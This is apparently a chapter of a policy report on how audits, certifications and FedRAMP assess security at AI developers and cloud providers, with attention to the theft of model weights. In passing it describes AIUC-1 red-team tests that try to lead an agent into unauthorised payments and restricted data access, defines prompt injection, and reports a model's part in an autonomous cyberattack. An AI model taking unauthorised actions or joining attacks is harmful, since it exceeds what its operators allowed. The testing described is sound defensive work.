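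An agency with skilled security staff may get better answers by asking its own questions, but an agency without them may go back to accepting whatever a supplier offers. Suppliers may also face a different questionnaire from every customer. Crowell's *Software De-Simplified* points out that the form was meant to standardise how the government evaluated software suppliers after the SolarWinds attack.

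### What a signature can and cannot do

An executive who can be prosecuted for signing a false statement has a reason not to lie. The threat can also improve security before anything goes wrong, at almost no cost to the government, because an executive who faces personal liability may demand proof from the engineers before signing.

The check covers only what the company knows about its own systems. Suppose a policy limits every engineer to the systems she needs, but an old server doesn't enforce it and nobody has noticed. The chief executive asks the security team, the team reports no problems, and he signs the form. The form is now wrong although no one has lied, and the flaw goes unnoticed until an assessor or an intruder tries the server. The criminal law on false statements does not apply to the chief executive, because he believed what he signed. California's SB 53 makes a similar allowance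 for reasonable good-faith mistakes.

Liability may even make such errors harder to find. The SEC built its case largely on frank slides and messages by SolarWinds staff, and security executives who supported the company in court warned that cases like this would discourage people from writing frankly. An engineer who expects a prosecutor to read her slides may raise a problem by phone instead, leaving managers and later auditors with less written evidence.

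The penalty also comes late, if it comes at all. The SEC sued SolarWinds more than three years after the first tainted update went out. In 2022, SolarWinds agreed to pay $26 million to settle a separate shareholder suit, but that money compensated investors and did not undo the SVR's theft from government agencies. A company that weighs such a sum in advance will also discount it by the chance of discovery. If it thinks there is a one-in-ten chance of having to pay $26 million, the expected cost is $2.6 million, so a $5 million repair appears to cost more than it saves.

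False claims about security may be even less likely to be discovered when an AI developer makes them. The SEC examined SolarWinds' messages because FireEye had found the attack and it had become widely known, whereas a theft of model weights may never be detected.

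## SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates

Technology companies that want an outside auditor to check their security claims mostly use two schemes. SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) is an examination by an accounting firm under rules from the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the US accountants' professional body. ISO/IEC 27001, usually shortened to ISO 27001, is an international standard for managing information security. A company earns a certificate by satisfying a certification body that it meets the standard. Many corporate customers want to see one or the other before they send a supplier their data, so a frontier developer that sells to businesses has a commercial reason to get both, whether or not it is worried about espionage.

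### How a SOC 2 examination works

A SOC 2 report begins with the company's own claims. *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), an appendix to a statement on the US Department of Labor's website, lists the report's parts. Management describes the system that provides the service and asserts in writing that the description is accurate and that the controls were well designed and worked. The accounting firm then gives its opinion on those claims and describes its tests and their results.

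The accountants measure the controls against the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria, which fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Management decides which categories to include, and nearly every report includes security. The criteria are general. In *SOC2 TSC 100A (2017)*, a copy of the text that a user named opexxx posted online in 2022, they cover integrity and ethical values, board oversight, staff competence and internal communication before risk. Under the risk guidance, the company identifies its information assets, judges how critical each one is and considers the threats to it, including malicious ones. The company decides how skilled an attacker to plan for and which controls to use, though the auditor has to agree that the controls are enough to meet the criteria.

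Suppose a company's control is to close employees' accounts within 24 hours of their departure. An accountant can test this in four ways. She can ask the administrator how it works (inquiry), watch him close an account (observation), compare the list of leavers with the dates their accounts closed (inspection), or pull the list of live accounts and rerun the company's check for ex-employees herself (re-performance). Inquiry is the weakest test because it amounts to taking the company's word, and accountants are not supposed to rely on it alone.

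Suppose 80 people left the company during the period. The accountant checks the records of 25 and finds two who kept their accounts for nine days after leaving. She lists this in the report as an exception, and management usually adds a reply. She then decides whether the exception is serious enough to change her opinion. If another control would have stopped the two leavers from reaching anything important, she will probably still give a clean opinion. If the lapse means the company failed to meet one of the criteria, she qualifies the opinion and explains why. A customer who asks only whether a supplier "has a SOC 2" will learn none of this, because a company with a qualified opinion also has a SOC 2 report.

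A Type 1 SOC 2 report covers the description of the company's system and the design of its controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked throughout a period, commonly six or twelve months. Only a Type 2 auditor would have found the two accounts that were closed late, because a Type 1 auditor would have checked only that the company had a sensible procedure for leavers.

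Even a Type 2 report covers controls only up to the day its period ends. Companies often fill the gap until the next report with a "bridge letter", in which management states that nothing important has changed since then. No auditor checks the letter, so customers rely on self-attestation for those months.

### What "reasonable assurance" means

According to *AT-C 205 Examination Engagements*, a summary of the accountants' standard for this kind of work, the auditor aims for "reasonable assurance" that the claims are free from material misstatement. Reasonable assurance is a high level of confidence, short of certainty, and the profession attaches no percentage to it. A misstatement is material if it would likely influence someone who relies on the report.

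The phrase "reasonable assurance" also appears in the claim that the auditor checks. According to the *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations*, management asserts that the controls gave reasonable assurance that the company achieved its "service commitments and system requirements". Management does not assert that the controls keep intruders out. A clean opinion therefore means that the accountant is fairly sure that the controls made it fairly likely that the company did what it had committed to do.

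What the examination covers depends a good deal on the company's service commitments, which are mostly promises to customers, such as keeping their prompts confidential. A developer that has promised nothing about its own weights could in principle keep all of these promises while a thief was copying the model. If it committed to protecting the weights, the auditor would have to consider whether its controls supported that commitment.

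The public normally can't read a SOC 2 report. Its use is restricted to the company and to others who know enough about the system to interpret it, such as customers, prospective customers, business partners and regulators. A developer can announce that it has a clean report without publishing the system description or any exceptions the auditor noted.

### How a company earns an ISO 27001 certificate

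ISO 27001 is mainly a standard for how a company manages security. It requires an information security management system, which consists of the policies, responsibilities and routines the company uses to find its risks, deal with them and check its own work.

The company first decides which activities, sites and systems the management system will cover, and writes this down as the scope. It then assesses the risks to information inside the scope. Staff estimate how likely each risk is and how bad its consequences would be, and compare the result with a threshold the company has set for itself. A named manager, the risk owner, is responsible for each risk.

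Next the company chooses controls to treat the risks. It must compare its choices with Annex A, the standard's long reference list of controls, which range from staff screening to encryption, to make sure that it has not overlooked anything necessary. In a Statement of Applicability, the company then lists the controls it considers necessary, states whether each is in place, and explains why it left out any Annex A controls. The risk owners approve the risk treatment plan and accept whatever risk remains.

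The audit has two stages. In stage 1 the auditor reads the documents and judges whether the company is ready. In stage 2 she interviews staff and looks at records to check that the company does what the documents describe. The company must fix any serious failure, or "major nonconformity", before it gets its certificate. For a minor one, a plan to fix it is generally enough. The certificate lasts three years. The certification body returns at least once a year for a shorter surveillance audit and carries out a fuller one before renewal.

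ISO 27001 certificates come from certification bodies, not from ISO itself. National accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain and ANAB in the United States, check that certification bodies are competent and impartial. This accreditation is optional, so a careful customer looks for the accreditation body's mark as well as the certificate.

The weak point of ISO 27001 against state-level attackers is that it lets a company choose to accept a risk. A developer's risk register might contain the entry "theft of weights by a foreign intelligence service", with a low likelihood and a severe impact. The developer could add encryption and better logging, conclude that stopping such a service entirely would cost too much, and have its head of security formally accept the remaining risk. It would have followed the standard. The auditor can object if the assessment is careless or if staff ignored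 the company's own method, but ISO 27001 sets no minimum level of resistance that the company must meet. The register names the attacker and records who accepted the risk, which is more than many developers have published, but it is an internal document and the certificate does not reproduce it.

### Who draws the boundary

Under both schemes, the company proposes the scope. The AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria* (2023) allows accountants to apply the criteria to an entire organisation or to part of it, such as a subsidiary or division. In practice, a SOC 2 examination generally covers the systems through which a company provides a service. A cluster used to train an unreleased model does not yet provide a service, so the company can leave it out without breaking any rule.

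Most developers rent at least some of their computers, so another company's staff guard and maintain the machines that hold the weights. Management can either include that supplier's relevant controls in the SOC 2 report (the "inclusive method") or leave them out (the "carve-out method"). If they are left out, a reader who wants to know about the data centre's physical security needs the supplier's own report, which may not cover the relevant building.

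Developers can have honest reasons for choosing a narrow scope. Customers want to know about the product they are buying, and each additional system costs money to examine and gives more outsiders a view of its weak points. But Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that when major risks fall outside the scope, customers may mistake limited findings for an endorsement of the whole system. The warning is sound, even though her firm, Schellman, sells these assessments and would gain if buyers demanded broader ones.

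Accountants also offer a broader examination, SOC for Cybersecurity, which generally covers an organisation's whole programme for managing cyber risk. Management is responsible for every control in that programme, including those that outside companies operate. The report is suitable for general use, so a developer could publish it. It would still be limited as evidence about the security of model weights, because management may narrow the scope to one business unit, and the auditor judges the controls against the company's own security objectives.

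### A scope statement and what it leaves out

Larkfield, a hypothetical AI developer, has a SOC 2 Type 2 report with this scope: "The Larkfield Enterprise API and web console, operated from the San Francisco office and two US cloud regions, from 1 January to 30 June 2026, for the security and confidentiality categories. The description excludes controls at Larkfield's cloud provider." Its ISO 27001 certificate covers "the management system for the operation and support of the Enterprise API". An API is the interface through which customers' software sends requests to the model.

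Larkfield can truthfully put both badges on its website. Its weights, however, are in more places than the machines that answer customers.

| Copy of the weights | Inside the scope? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Released model on the machines that answer customers | Partly | The machines belong to the API system, but the cloud provider controls the building and the hardware |
| Saved copies from training, on the training cluster | No | Training is not part of operating the API |
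| Copy in the researchers' shared storage | No | Staff use it for experiments, and no customer's request reaches it |
| Next model, not yet released | No | It has no customers |
| Copy that a partner company hosts under licence | No | The partner runs a separate service |

A thief needs only one of these, as in RAND's example of the second, less protected copy, and the unreleased model may well be the most valuable.

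The report's dates also limit what it covers. Suppose Larkfield moved the released model to a third cloud region in July. The report doesn't cover July or that region.

An outsider can still learn something about the rest of the company from the audits. Larkfield's staff probably sign in to everything through one system, carry the same kind of laptop and go through the same background checks. If the auditors tested those controls for the API, the training cluster benefits from them too. But a reader cannot tell whether the cluster uses the common sign-in system or whether engineers reach it with separate keys. ISO 27001 does require a company to consider how activities inside the scope depend on those outside it, so a good auditor would look at how a finished model moves from the cluster to the API. She would have no duty to inspect the cluster itself.

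A scope meant to address theft would start from the weights and cover "all systems, at any site, that create, store, copy or run the weights of Larkfield's models, released or unreleased, including systems that suppliers and partners operate". Larkfield could request this scope under either scheme. It would first have to find all the copies, which would be worth doing even without an audit.

### How far either scheme requires a penetration test

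Neither scheme requires a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break in. Under SOC 2's criterion CC4.1, a company evaluates whether its controls are present and functioning. In opexxx's copy, a "point of focus", a piece of guidance attached to the criterion, lists penetration testing as one example of an evaluation, alongside internal audits and independent certifications such as ISO's. A company might therefore use its ISO 27001 certificate to satisfy part of CC4.1.

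*SOC audit reporting guidance is changing*, a note by the accounting firm DiSanto Priest, explains that a company does not have to address every point of focus and that management should adapt them to its circumstances. EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) reports that when the AICPA revised the guidance in 2022, it stressed that whether a point of focus applies varies from case to case. The new points include some on software patches and some on threats to data recovery, the latter added in response to ransomware.

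Annex A of ISO 27001 includes controls on managing technical vulnerabilities and on security testing during software development. A penetration test is one way to meet these controls, but automated scanning may satisfy an auditor, and the company can exclude a control if it has a good reason.

Many companies buy a yearly penetration test because customers and auditors expect to see one. The auditor reads the tester's report, checks its date and looks for evidence that the company fixed what the tester found, but takes no part in the test itself. The company also agrees the scope of the test, which may cover only the customer-facing website. The rules for accountants who rely on other people's evidence may soon get stricter. Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards* describes new requirements for an accountant who relies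 on information that someone else has reported on, and these could well apply to a penetration tester's findings.

### Do certified companies suffer fewer breaches?

Breaches at certified companies, which critics of both schemes often cite, are weak evidence against the schemes because so many companies are certified. Suppose that 90 of every 100 software suppliers hold a SOC 2 report, and that holding one halves the risk of a breach. If the ten suppliers without a report suffer two breaches over some period, the 90 with a report would suffer nine. About 82 per cent of the breaches would then be at suppliers with a report, even though holding one halved the risk.

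Comparing breach rates is fairer but can make certification look more or less effective than it is. Companies that seek certification may already have taken security more seriously, in which case a lower breach rate would partly reflect habits that came before the certificate. They may also be larger and hold more valuable data, which attracts more attacks.

Differences in detection also distort the figures. Both schemes push companies to monitor their systems and record incidents, so a certified company may notice more of its intrusions. For example, two groups of 1,000 companies, one certified and one not, might each have 50 intrusions. If the certified companies notice 60 per cent of theirs and the others 30 per cent, a researcher who counts known breaches will find 30 in the first group and 15 in the second. Certification will appear to double the risk of a breach, although it only improved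 detection.

A convincing study would follow the same companies before and after certification and compare them with similar companies that became certified later. It would include breaches that the companies did not disclose themselves, such as those discovered when stolen records turn up for sale. It would also have to record whether each breached system was within the audit's scope, since a breach in a system that no auditor examined is poor evidence about the audit. Such data is hard to assemble because neither scheme requires a company to publish its later breaches.

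Data on breaches mainly covers theft by criminals. Stolen customer records come to light because thieves sell them or demand a ransom, and because privacy laws in many places force companies to tell the people affected. A state's theft of model weights would probably never appear in the data. If certified companies had half as many breaches, that would be a good argument for certification as protection against OC1 to OC3, the attacker classes from amateurs to crime syndicates, but it wouldn't show how those companies would fare against OC4 or OC5.

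### Adding technical tests of AI agents

In October 2026 the AICPA announced a joint offering with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells insurance for AI agents. The offering pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC's certificate, AIUC-1. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. Desai welcomes the combination of established audit practice with technical tests that AIUC repeats every quarter.

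The security executive Lenny Zeltser writes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls. It also covers risks that SOC 2 usually doesn't, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. Once a year, an accredited auditor collects evidence and writes the report. Schellman was the first auditor to be accredited. AIUC runs the technical tests itself.

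AIUC gives an example in its *Response to Consultation*, written for the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The risk is that a bank's agent pays out a refund it should not. The controls include a list of permitted payment tools, a limit on transaction value, a log of every tool use and, in some cases, a person's approval. A tester then tries to get the agent to take unauthorised actions, reach restricted data and make decisions outside its task. The report records the pass criteria, what went wrong, how the company fixed it and whether the fix worked in a second test. The bank decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

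This improves on inspecting records because someone tests the system by attacking it. Quarterly testing also suits products that change every few weeks. But Zeltser points out that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so a buyer has to ask for the latest quarterly results, and that documents alone can satisfy some of the controls on safety and harm to society.

AIUC-1 adds little to the protection of weights because it covers what an agent does with the access its owner gives it. Many companies that sell agents use another company's model over the internet and have no weights to protect. AIUC argues that assessing the underlying model alone cannot establish whether an agent built on it is under proper control. An assessment of the agent doesn't show whether the weights are secure either, since a payment agent may refuse every improper refund while a thief copies its underlying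 model from the developer's storage.

Two of AIUC-1's requirements could help protect a frontier developer's models. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists encryption, access controls and authorisation for the environment where a model is deployed. If a developer certified an agent that ran on its own model, this could cover the machines that serve the weights to customers. CompliancePoint also lists safeguards against probing or scraping a model's public interface, which might hinder distillation. Neither requirement would automatically extend to a training cluster or a researcher's copy of the weights. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", as Zeltser notes, so the seller decides which agent to certify and which tools and data flows to include.

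AIUC also writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificate and sells insurance to the companies that pass. Its founders argue that AIUC has a reason to test agents hard because it would have to pay claims on bad ones. Its incentive to test the security of model weights is probably weaker, since most of the harm from a stolen frontier model would fall on people AIUC doesn't insure.

An audit of weight security could still use AIUC's approach to timing. In its consultation response, AIUC recommends a new, targeted assessment whenever something important changes, including the hosting, a critical supplier or the permissions of people and software. Under such a rule, Larkfield's move to a third cloud region in July would have required a new assessment that month.

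The AICPA is also revising the SOC 2 criteria. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the draft adds points of focus on AI governance, prompt manipulation, training data poisoning and the risks of automated decisions, among other subjects. Theft of model weights is not among the subjects it lists. The AICPA is taking comments until 15 January 2027. If it approves the new criteria, they will apply to examinations beginning on or after 31 December 2027, though companies may adopt them earlier.

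A second proposal may matter more for weights. Isaac O'Bannon (2026) reports in *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* that the AICPA also wants to update the rules for how a company describes its system, the part of the report where the boundary appears. If those rules required a developer to list every place it keeps a copy of its weights, a customer could at least see which copies the auditor had not examined.

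## FedRAMP and the 2023 theft of US government email from Microsoft's cloud

Under SOC 2 and ISO 27001, the audited company has considerable influence over which controls the auditor checks. A large enough customer can set the list of controls itself, as the US government does for cloud services through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). OMB set up FedRAMP in December 2011, and the General Services Administration (GSA) runs it. RAND has outlined a similar programme for AI developers, several of which now sell services that have been through FedRAMP.

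### How a service gets approved

Before FedRAMP, each agency vetted cloud services for itself, and agencies sometimes interpreted the same federal rules differently. FedRAMP was meant to examine a service once and let every agency reuse the results.

The traditional process, which is now being replaced, starts by rating a service Low, Moderate or High according to the harm a breach could do. High is for data whose loss could have a severe or catastrophic effect on an agency's work, assets or people. Each rating has a baseline, a list of controls drawn from NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53. The current baselines contain about 150 controls at Low, a little over 320 at Moderate and about 410 at High.

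The provider writes a security plan that defines the system's boundary and explains how the system meets each control. The provider then hires and pays an accredited outside firm to test the controls. For Moderate and High services, the firm must also perform a penetration test, which neither SOC 2 nor ISO 27001 requires.

An official at an agency that wants the service reads the results and decides whether to accept the remaining risk. FedRAMP's staff review the same package and, if it satisfies them, list the service as authorised. Under ISO 27001 the company accepts its own remaining risk, but under FedRAMP a customer whose data is at stake decides. Each agency that later uses the service is supposed to decide for itself. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* says that far too many people, inside and outside government, mistook an authorisation for a blanket acceptance of risk by the whole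 government. FedRAMP now calls it a "certification".

Continuous monitoring begins after approval. The provider scans for known flaws every month and lists the ones it has not fixed, with deadlines, in a plan of action and milestones. The assessor returns once a year. FedRAMP says that in practice people came to treat "continuous monitoring" as another name for vulnerability scans, and that providers mostly used the plans to tolerate weaknesses for long periods.

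### The theft

In May and June 2023, a group of hackers that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read email in Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private security experts. The review links the group to the Chinese government and describes its purpose as espionage.

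The hackers got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals. The victims included the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. They had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The hackers could have taken far more, because their method worked on essentially any Exchange Online account in the world. According to the news organisation ProPublica, they had broken into GCC, the cheaper version of Microsoft's government cloud, which FedRAMP had authorised.

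A customer, the State Department, discovered the intrusion. Its security team noticed odd access to the department's mail on 15 June, and the next day a rule the team had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", raised several alerts. The rule had given false alarms before, but the team investigated and called Microsoft. The rule relied on a log that Microsoft supplied only with a premium licence, which few if any of the other victims had bought. When the Commerce Department learned a week later that it was also a victim, Microsoft could not supply the same log for the earlier weeks because the company had never collected it.

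Microsoft at first assumed that the hackers had stolen passwords or taken over someone's device. The company took until 26 June to work out that they had one of its own signing keys, the secrets its systems use to prove that a user has logged in.

### Why the board called it preventable

The stolen key dated from 2016 and belonged to Microsoft's consumer accounts. Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021. But the company replaced consumer keys by hand, and it stopped in 2021 after the procedure caused a major outage. It had no system to replace them automatically and no alert for keys that were too old. A separate flaw let a consumer key open business and government mailboxes.

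The board concluded that the intrusion "should never have occurred". If Microsoft had kept replacing its keys, the 2016 key would have been useless by 2023. Without the second flaw, the hackers could not have used the key to read the State Department's mail. The board also interviewed the other big US cloud companies and found that they had safeguards Microsoft lacked. It called Microsoft's security culture inadequate and traced the failures to management decisions that put other things ahead of security.

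The board finished its review without learning how the hackers got the key. Microsoft had drawn up 46 hypotheses. In September 2023 it said in a blog post that the key had probably leaked through a file saved when a system crashed. Soon afterwards it realised that it had found no such file containing the key, but it did not correct the post until March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. Microsoft told the board that the errors were "not material". The board disagreed, because customers who believed that Microsoft had found the cause would also believe that it had fixed the problem.

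Microsoft cooperated fully with the review. It had announced a programme of security reforms, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023. In June 2024 its president, Brad Smith, told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for every issue the board had raised. Joyce (2024), a member of the board, credited Microsoft in *Cyber Safety Review Board* with significant effort to remove old technology and improve its basic security.

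### Would a better audit have found the fault?

The board found that the government's own rules did not "consistently require sound practices around key management or token issuance". A token is a digital pass signed with a key. An assessor could therefore have checked every control on the list without checking whether the provider managed its keys and issued tokens soundly.

The board did not establish whether any assessor had looked at the consumer keys. Assessors could easily have left them out, because agencies were buying government email and the stolen key came from a consumer system that Microsoft had designed more than 20 years earlier. Like the hypothetical Larkfield's weights, the key may have been outside the boundary that the assessors were hired to examine.

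A better audit might well have prevented the theft. An assessor with no special skill could have asked for a list of every active signing key and its creation date, and would have seen one from 2016 that was past its retirement date. A penetration tester might also have found the second flaw by trying a consumer login on a government mailbox, using a test key from Microsoft. By the board's reasoning, fixing either flaw would have protected the State Department from this attack.

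However, Microsoft already knew that it had stopped replacing the keys. An auditor's finding might have become another item in a plan of action, with a deadline that was repeatedly postponed. Even Microsoft did not know about the second flaw, and a tester with only a few weeks would have had to think of the one test among thousands that would reveal it. Storm-0558 was also persistent. Researchers had tracked it for more than 20 years, and almost as soon as Microsoft cancelled the key, the group was sending deceptive emails to try to get back into the same mailboxes.

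The first case is stronger, at least for this theft, because Microsoft had not replaced an old key. Audits are good at finding missing controls of this kind, and a federal customer that heard about the key could have insisted on a replacement. The second case is more convincing about the attacker. Storm-0558 got in through gaps that Microsoft could have closed, so the theft is weak evidence of how a well-run cloud would have fared against the same group.

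The board recommended that FedRAMP re-examine older authorisations, bring in government experts for special reviews in high-impact cases, and require providers to give customers security logs at no extra cost. It also wanted CISA to check each year which safeguards the major providers had in place and to publish the results, including the name of any company that refused to answer.

### The review of GCC High

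A more thorough audit works only if the provider answers the auditor's questions. ProPublica's 2026 investigation describes FedRAMP's attempt at such an audit of GCC High, a separate Microsoft product for more sensitive government data. The account relies on internal documents and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

The Justice Department approved GCC High for its own use in early 2020, after an outside assessment, and the package reached FedRAMP that April. Reviewers asked for diagrams of how data moved between servers and where it was encrypted. Microsoft said this was too difficult, so the reviewers suggested starting with Exchange Online alone. Months later Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that left out where data was encrypted and decrypted. By October 2023 FedRAMP had spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 technical sessions,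 but still had no adequate diagrams. It ended the review and told Microsoft to start again.

Microsoft blames FedRAMP's requests. John Bergin, who represented the company in the talks, told ProPublica that no standard existed for such drawings, so something was always missing. He also argued that FedRAMP should accept the assessors' findings because it accredits them. That argument holds only if the assessors' reports were complete, and a former reviewer says that two firms Microsoft had hired, Coalfire and Kratos, privately told FedRAMP they could hardly get the information they needed for a proper assessment. Kratos says it would never approve a product it could not fully vet, and stands by its recommendation of GCC High. Coalfire did not answer ProPublica's questions.

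A new FedRAMP director restarted the review of GCC High in 2024 with a different team. The team finished reviewing only two of the product's many services and reported "a lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorised GCC High anyway, on 26 December 2024, with conditions and a warning to agencies about unknown risks. The rules had let agencies use the product during the review, and by then so many were using it that the team thought a refusal would cause too much disruption. Microsoft says it never received the team's criticism and that it has since met the conditions.

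An audit can also miss what the provider leaves out of its paperwork. In 2025 ProPublica revealed that Microsoft used engineers in China to maintain government cloud systems, supervised by American "digital escorts". The escorts often lacked the expertise to follow the engineers' work, according to *Zero Trust*, the Online Journalism Awards' summary of the reporting. Microsoft concedes that its written security plan for GCC High did not mention foreign engineers, but says it told Justice Department officials about them before 2020. It has since stopped using engineers in China for this work.

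Staff may also deceive assessors outright. In a case unrelated to Microsoft, prosecutors accuse a former employee of the consultancy Accenture of hiding a cloud platform's defects from its assessors, including during demonstrations. She has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors have not charged Accenture, which says it reported the matter itself.

### FedRAMP 20x

The slow pace that frustrated Microsoft affected everyone. FedRAMP (2025) wrote that the programme was "in crisis" in late 2024. Final authorisation took more than a year, sometimes nearly two, and only a little over 350 services had received it in 13 years. In March 2025 GSA announced a redesign called FedRAMP 20x.

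FedRAMP 20x mainly changes the evidence that providers give. Under the old process, a provider might write a paragraph saying that it replaced its signing keys every year. Under 20x, it uses automated checks where possible to show that it meets a set of "Key Security Indicators". For example, a script could list every active key each night and report a failure if any was more than a year old. An outside assessor still takes part and can read both the script and its results.

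Such a script would have flagged the 2016 consumer key on its first night if someone had set it to check the right system. Microsoft had already automated key replacement for its business customers, so a check that covered only their keys would have passed every night while the consumer key stayed in use. Automation makes it much harder for a known control to lapse unnoticed between annual visits, but someone still has to decide what to check. FedRAMP (2026) reports that assessors in the second pilot liked working closely with providers but were unsure how deep and broad their testing should be.

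FedRAMP's new rules took effect on 4 July 2026, and most enforcement is set to begin in January 2027. Classes A to D replace the old ratings. Class A is a new entry level, and Classes B, C and D roughly match the old Low, Moderate and High. According to *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, providers must report every quarter and give notice of some security incidents within 15 minutes. FedRAMP will accept no new applications under the old process after 11 June 2027.

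Other changes give providers more freedom. FedRAMP has dropped most of the specific values it used to set within the SP 800-53 controls, and expects providers to choose their own and compete on quality. An agency now has to read the provider's choices before it knows how strict a control is. FedRAMP has also replaced the plan of action and milestones with a list of "Accepted Weaknesses", which is a more accurate name.

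FedRAMP approvals rose from 49 in the 2024 fiscal year, according to FedScoop, to 144 in 2025, by FedRAMP's own count. The programme did this with fewer people: ProPublica puts its staff at about two dozen and its yearly budget at $10 million, the lowest in a decade. Former staff told ProPublica that the programme had become little more than a rubber stamp. GSA points to "significant reforms" and says FedRAMP's role is to make sure that agencies have the information to decide whether a service is secure enough, not to decide for them. In a 2024 memorandum, the White House had asked for an expert programme that could test providers' claims. Many agencies lack the staff to test those claims themselves.

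### Where AI developers' services stand

FedRAMP has prioritized AI services. The table shows the status of the best known ones in November 2026, according to Will (2026) in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* and Anthropic's *Claude for government*.

| Service | Status | Whose environment |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Enterprise and API | Full 20x certification, Class C | Perplexity's |
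| OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise and API | 20x pilot certification, Class C | OpenAI's |
| Google's Gemini for Government | 20x pilot certification, Class B | Google's |
| Claude for Government | Authorised at High | Palantir's |
| Claude Enterprise | In process under 20x, not yet certified | Anthropic's |
| Anthropic's own API | Not authorised | Anthropic's |

Anthropic reached the High level by running its government product inside a boundary for which Palantir, a software contractor, already had approval. Agencies can also use Claude through Amazon's and Google's authorised clouds. No service has yet earned Class D, the 20x equivalent of High, though FedRAMP proposed requirements for a pilot in October.

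Anthropic explains that FedRAMP certifies cloud services, and that a model is a software component running inside one. A certificate is therefore not an assessment of the model's behaviour. Kelley (2026) reports in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that OpenAI offered agencies its GPT-5.6 models through the authorised version of ChatGPT only weeks after one of the models had taken part in an autonomous cyberattack.

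A certificate is also limited evidence that the weights are secure. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* describes the government products as separate versions with fewer features than the commercial ones. As with Larkfield's audits, the certificate may leave out other machines that hold the weights. Any copy of Claude's weights inside Palantir's boundary should benefit from FedRAMP's High controls, but Palantir's approval does not protect the copies Anthropic keeps elsewhere. The agency official who approves the service is deciding about risk to the agency's own data. Nobody in the process is responsible for deciding whether the country can accept the risk that a foreign intelligence service will copy the model.

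## US defence contractors move from self-assessment to outside assessment

The US defence department buys goods and services from about 200,000 companies, many of which keep sensitive government information on their own computers. Since the end of 2017 the department has required those companies to meet a list of security requirements, and has mostly let them judge for themselves whether they do. In 2020 it began preparing to have outsiders check them against the same list. It suspended the main round of outside checks in July 2026, four months before that round was due to begin. The list has barely changed since 2017, so the programme offers the closest available comparison between self-assessment and outside assessment.

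### The 110 requirements and the score

The list protects "controlled unclassified information" (CUI), typically material such as a technical drawing of a weapon part, which is not secret enough to classify but which agencies must still safeguard. NIST wrote Special Publication 800-171 for companies that hold such information. Its 110 requirements fall into 14 groups. Among other things, a company must limit each user's access to what the job requires, scan its systems for known flaws, control the use of USB sticks and require multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password).

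NIST published the standard in June 2015, and contractors had until 31 December 2017 to comply. DIBCAC (2020), the department's team of security assessors, explains that the standard focuses on confidentiality because the department and NIST thought other aims, such as keeping systems available, mattered less on contractors' networks. It is therefore more relevant to the theft of model weights than a standard written mainly to keep services running.

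According to workshop slides from NDIA (2019), a defence trade association, contractors at first vouched for their own security with two documents. A security plan described their systems, and a plan of action listed the requirements they had not yet met. A contractor could therefore accept the contract clause before meeting many of the requirements.

Since 30 November 2020 contractors have also had to file a score. A company starts with 110 points and loses five, three or one for each requirement it has not met, depending on how much the gap matters. The lowest possible score is −203, according to Ancitus, a compliance vendor. A company loses five points if it has no multifactor authentication, and three if it uses it only for remote users and administrators.

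The company works out the score itself and uploads it to a government database. The *NIST Requirement Notice*, a government notice to recipients of federal funds, calls this a "Basic" assessment and normally accepts one up to three years old. Government assessors can then do a "Medium" assessment, in which they read the security plan, or a "High" one, in which they also test the controls.

An assessor can check a score by recalculating it, but the score is a crude summary. A company without multifactor authentication and a company with five minor gaps can both report a score of 105.

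### What the inspector general found

In 2018 the secretary of defence asked the department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, to find out whether contractors were protecting this information. DoD OIG's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) started with 26 of the 12,075 contractors that had contracts worth $1 million or more. The auditors excluded 17 because their contracts had expired, involved no such information, or kept it on government systems, and added one company from an earlier audit. Of the resulting ten, they tested the controls of nine, all with the security clause in their contracts, and examined only the handling of a single incident at the tenth.

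| Weakness | Contractors, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Accounts did not lock soon enough after inactivity or failed logins | 8 |
| No enforced multifactor authentication | 7 |
| Weak passwords allowed | 7 |
| Known flaws not fixed in time | 6 |
| Information on removable media not protected | 6 |
| Users had more access than their duties required | 3 |
| No proper reports or reviews of system activity | 3 |

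The inspector general did not choose the sample at random, so these figures cannot give a failure rate for the whole industry. Even in a random sample, seven failures out of nine would have been consistent with a true rate from about 40 to 97 per cent. Some of the faults are also open to dispute. The department's own information office rejected the inspector general's call for 15-character passwords and faster lockouts, arguing that federal rules did not allow the department to demand them.

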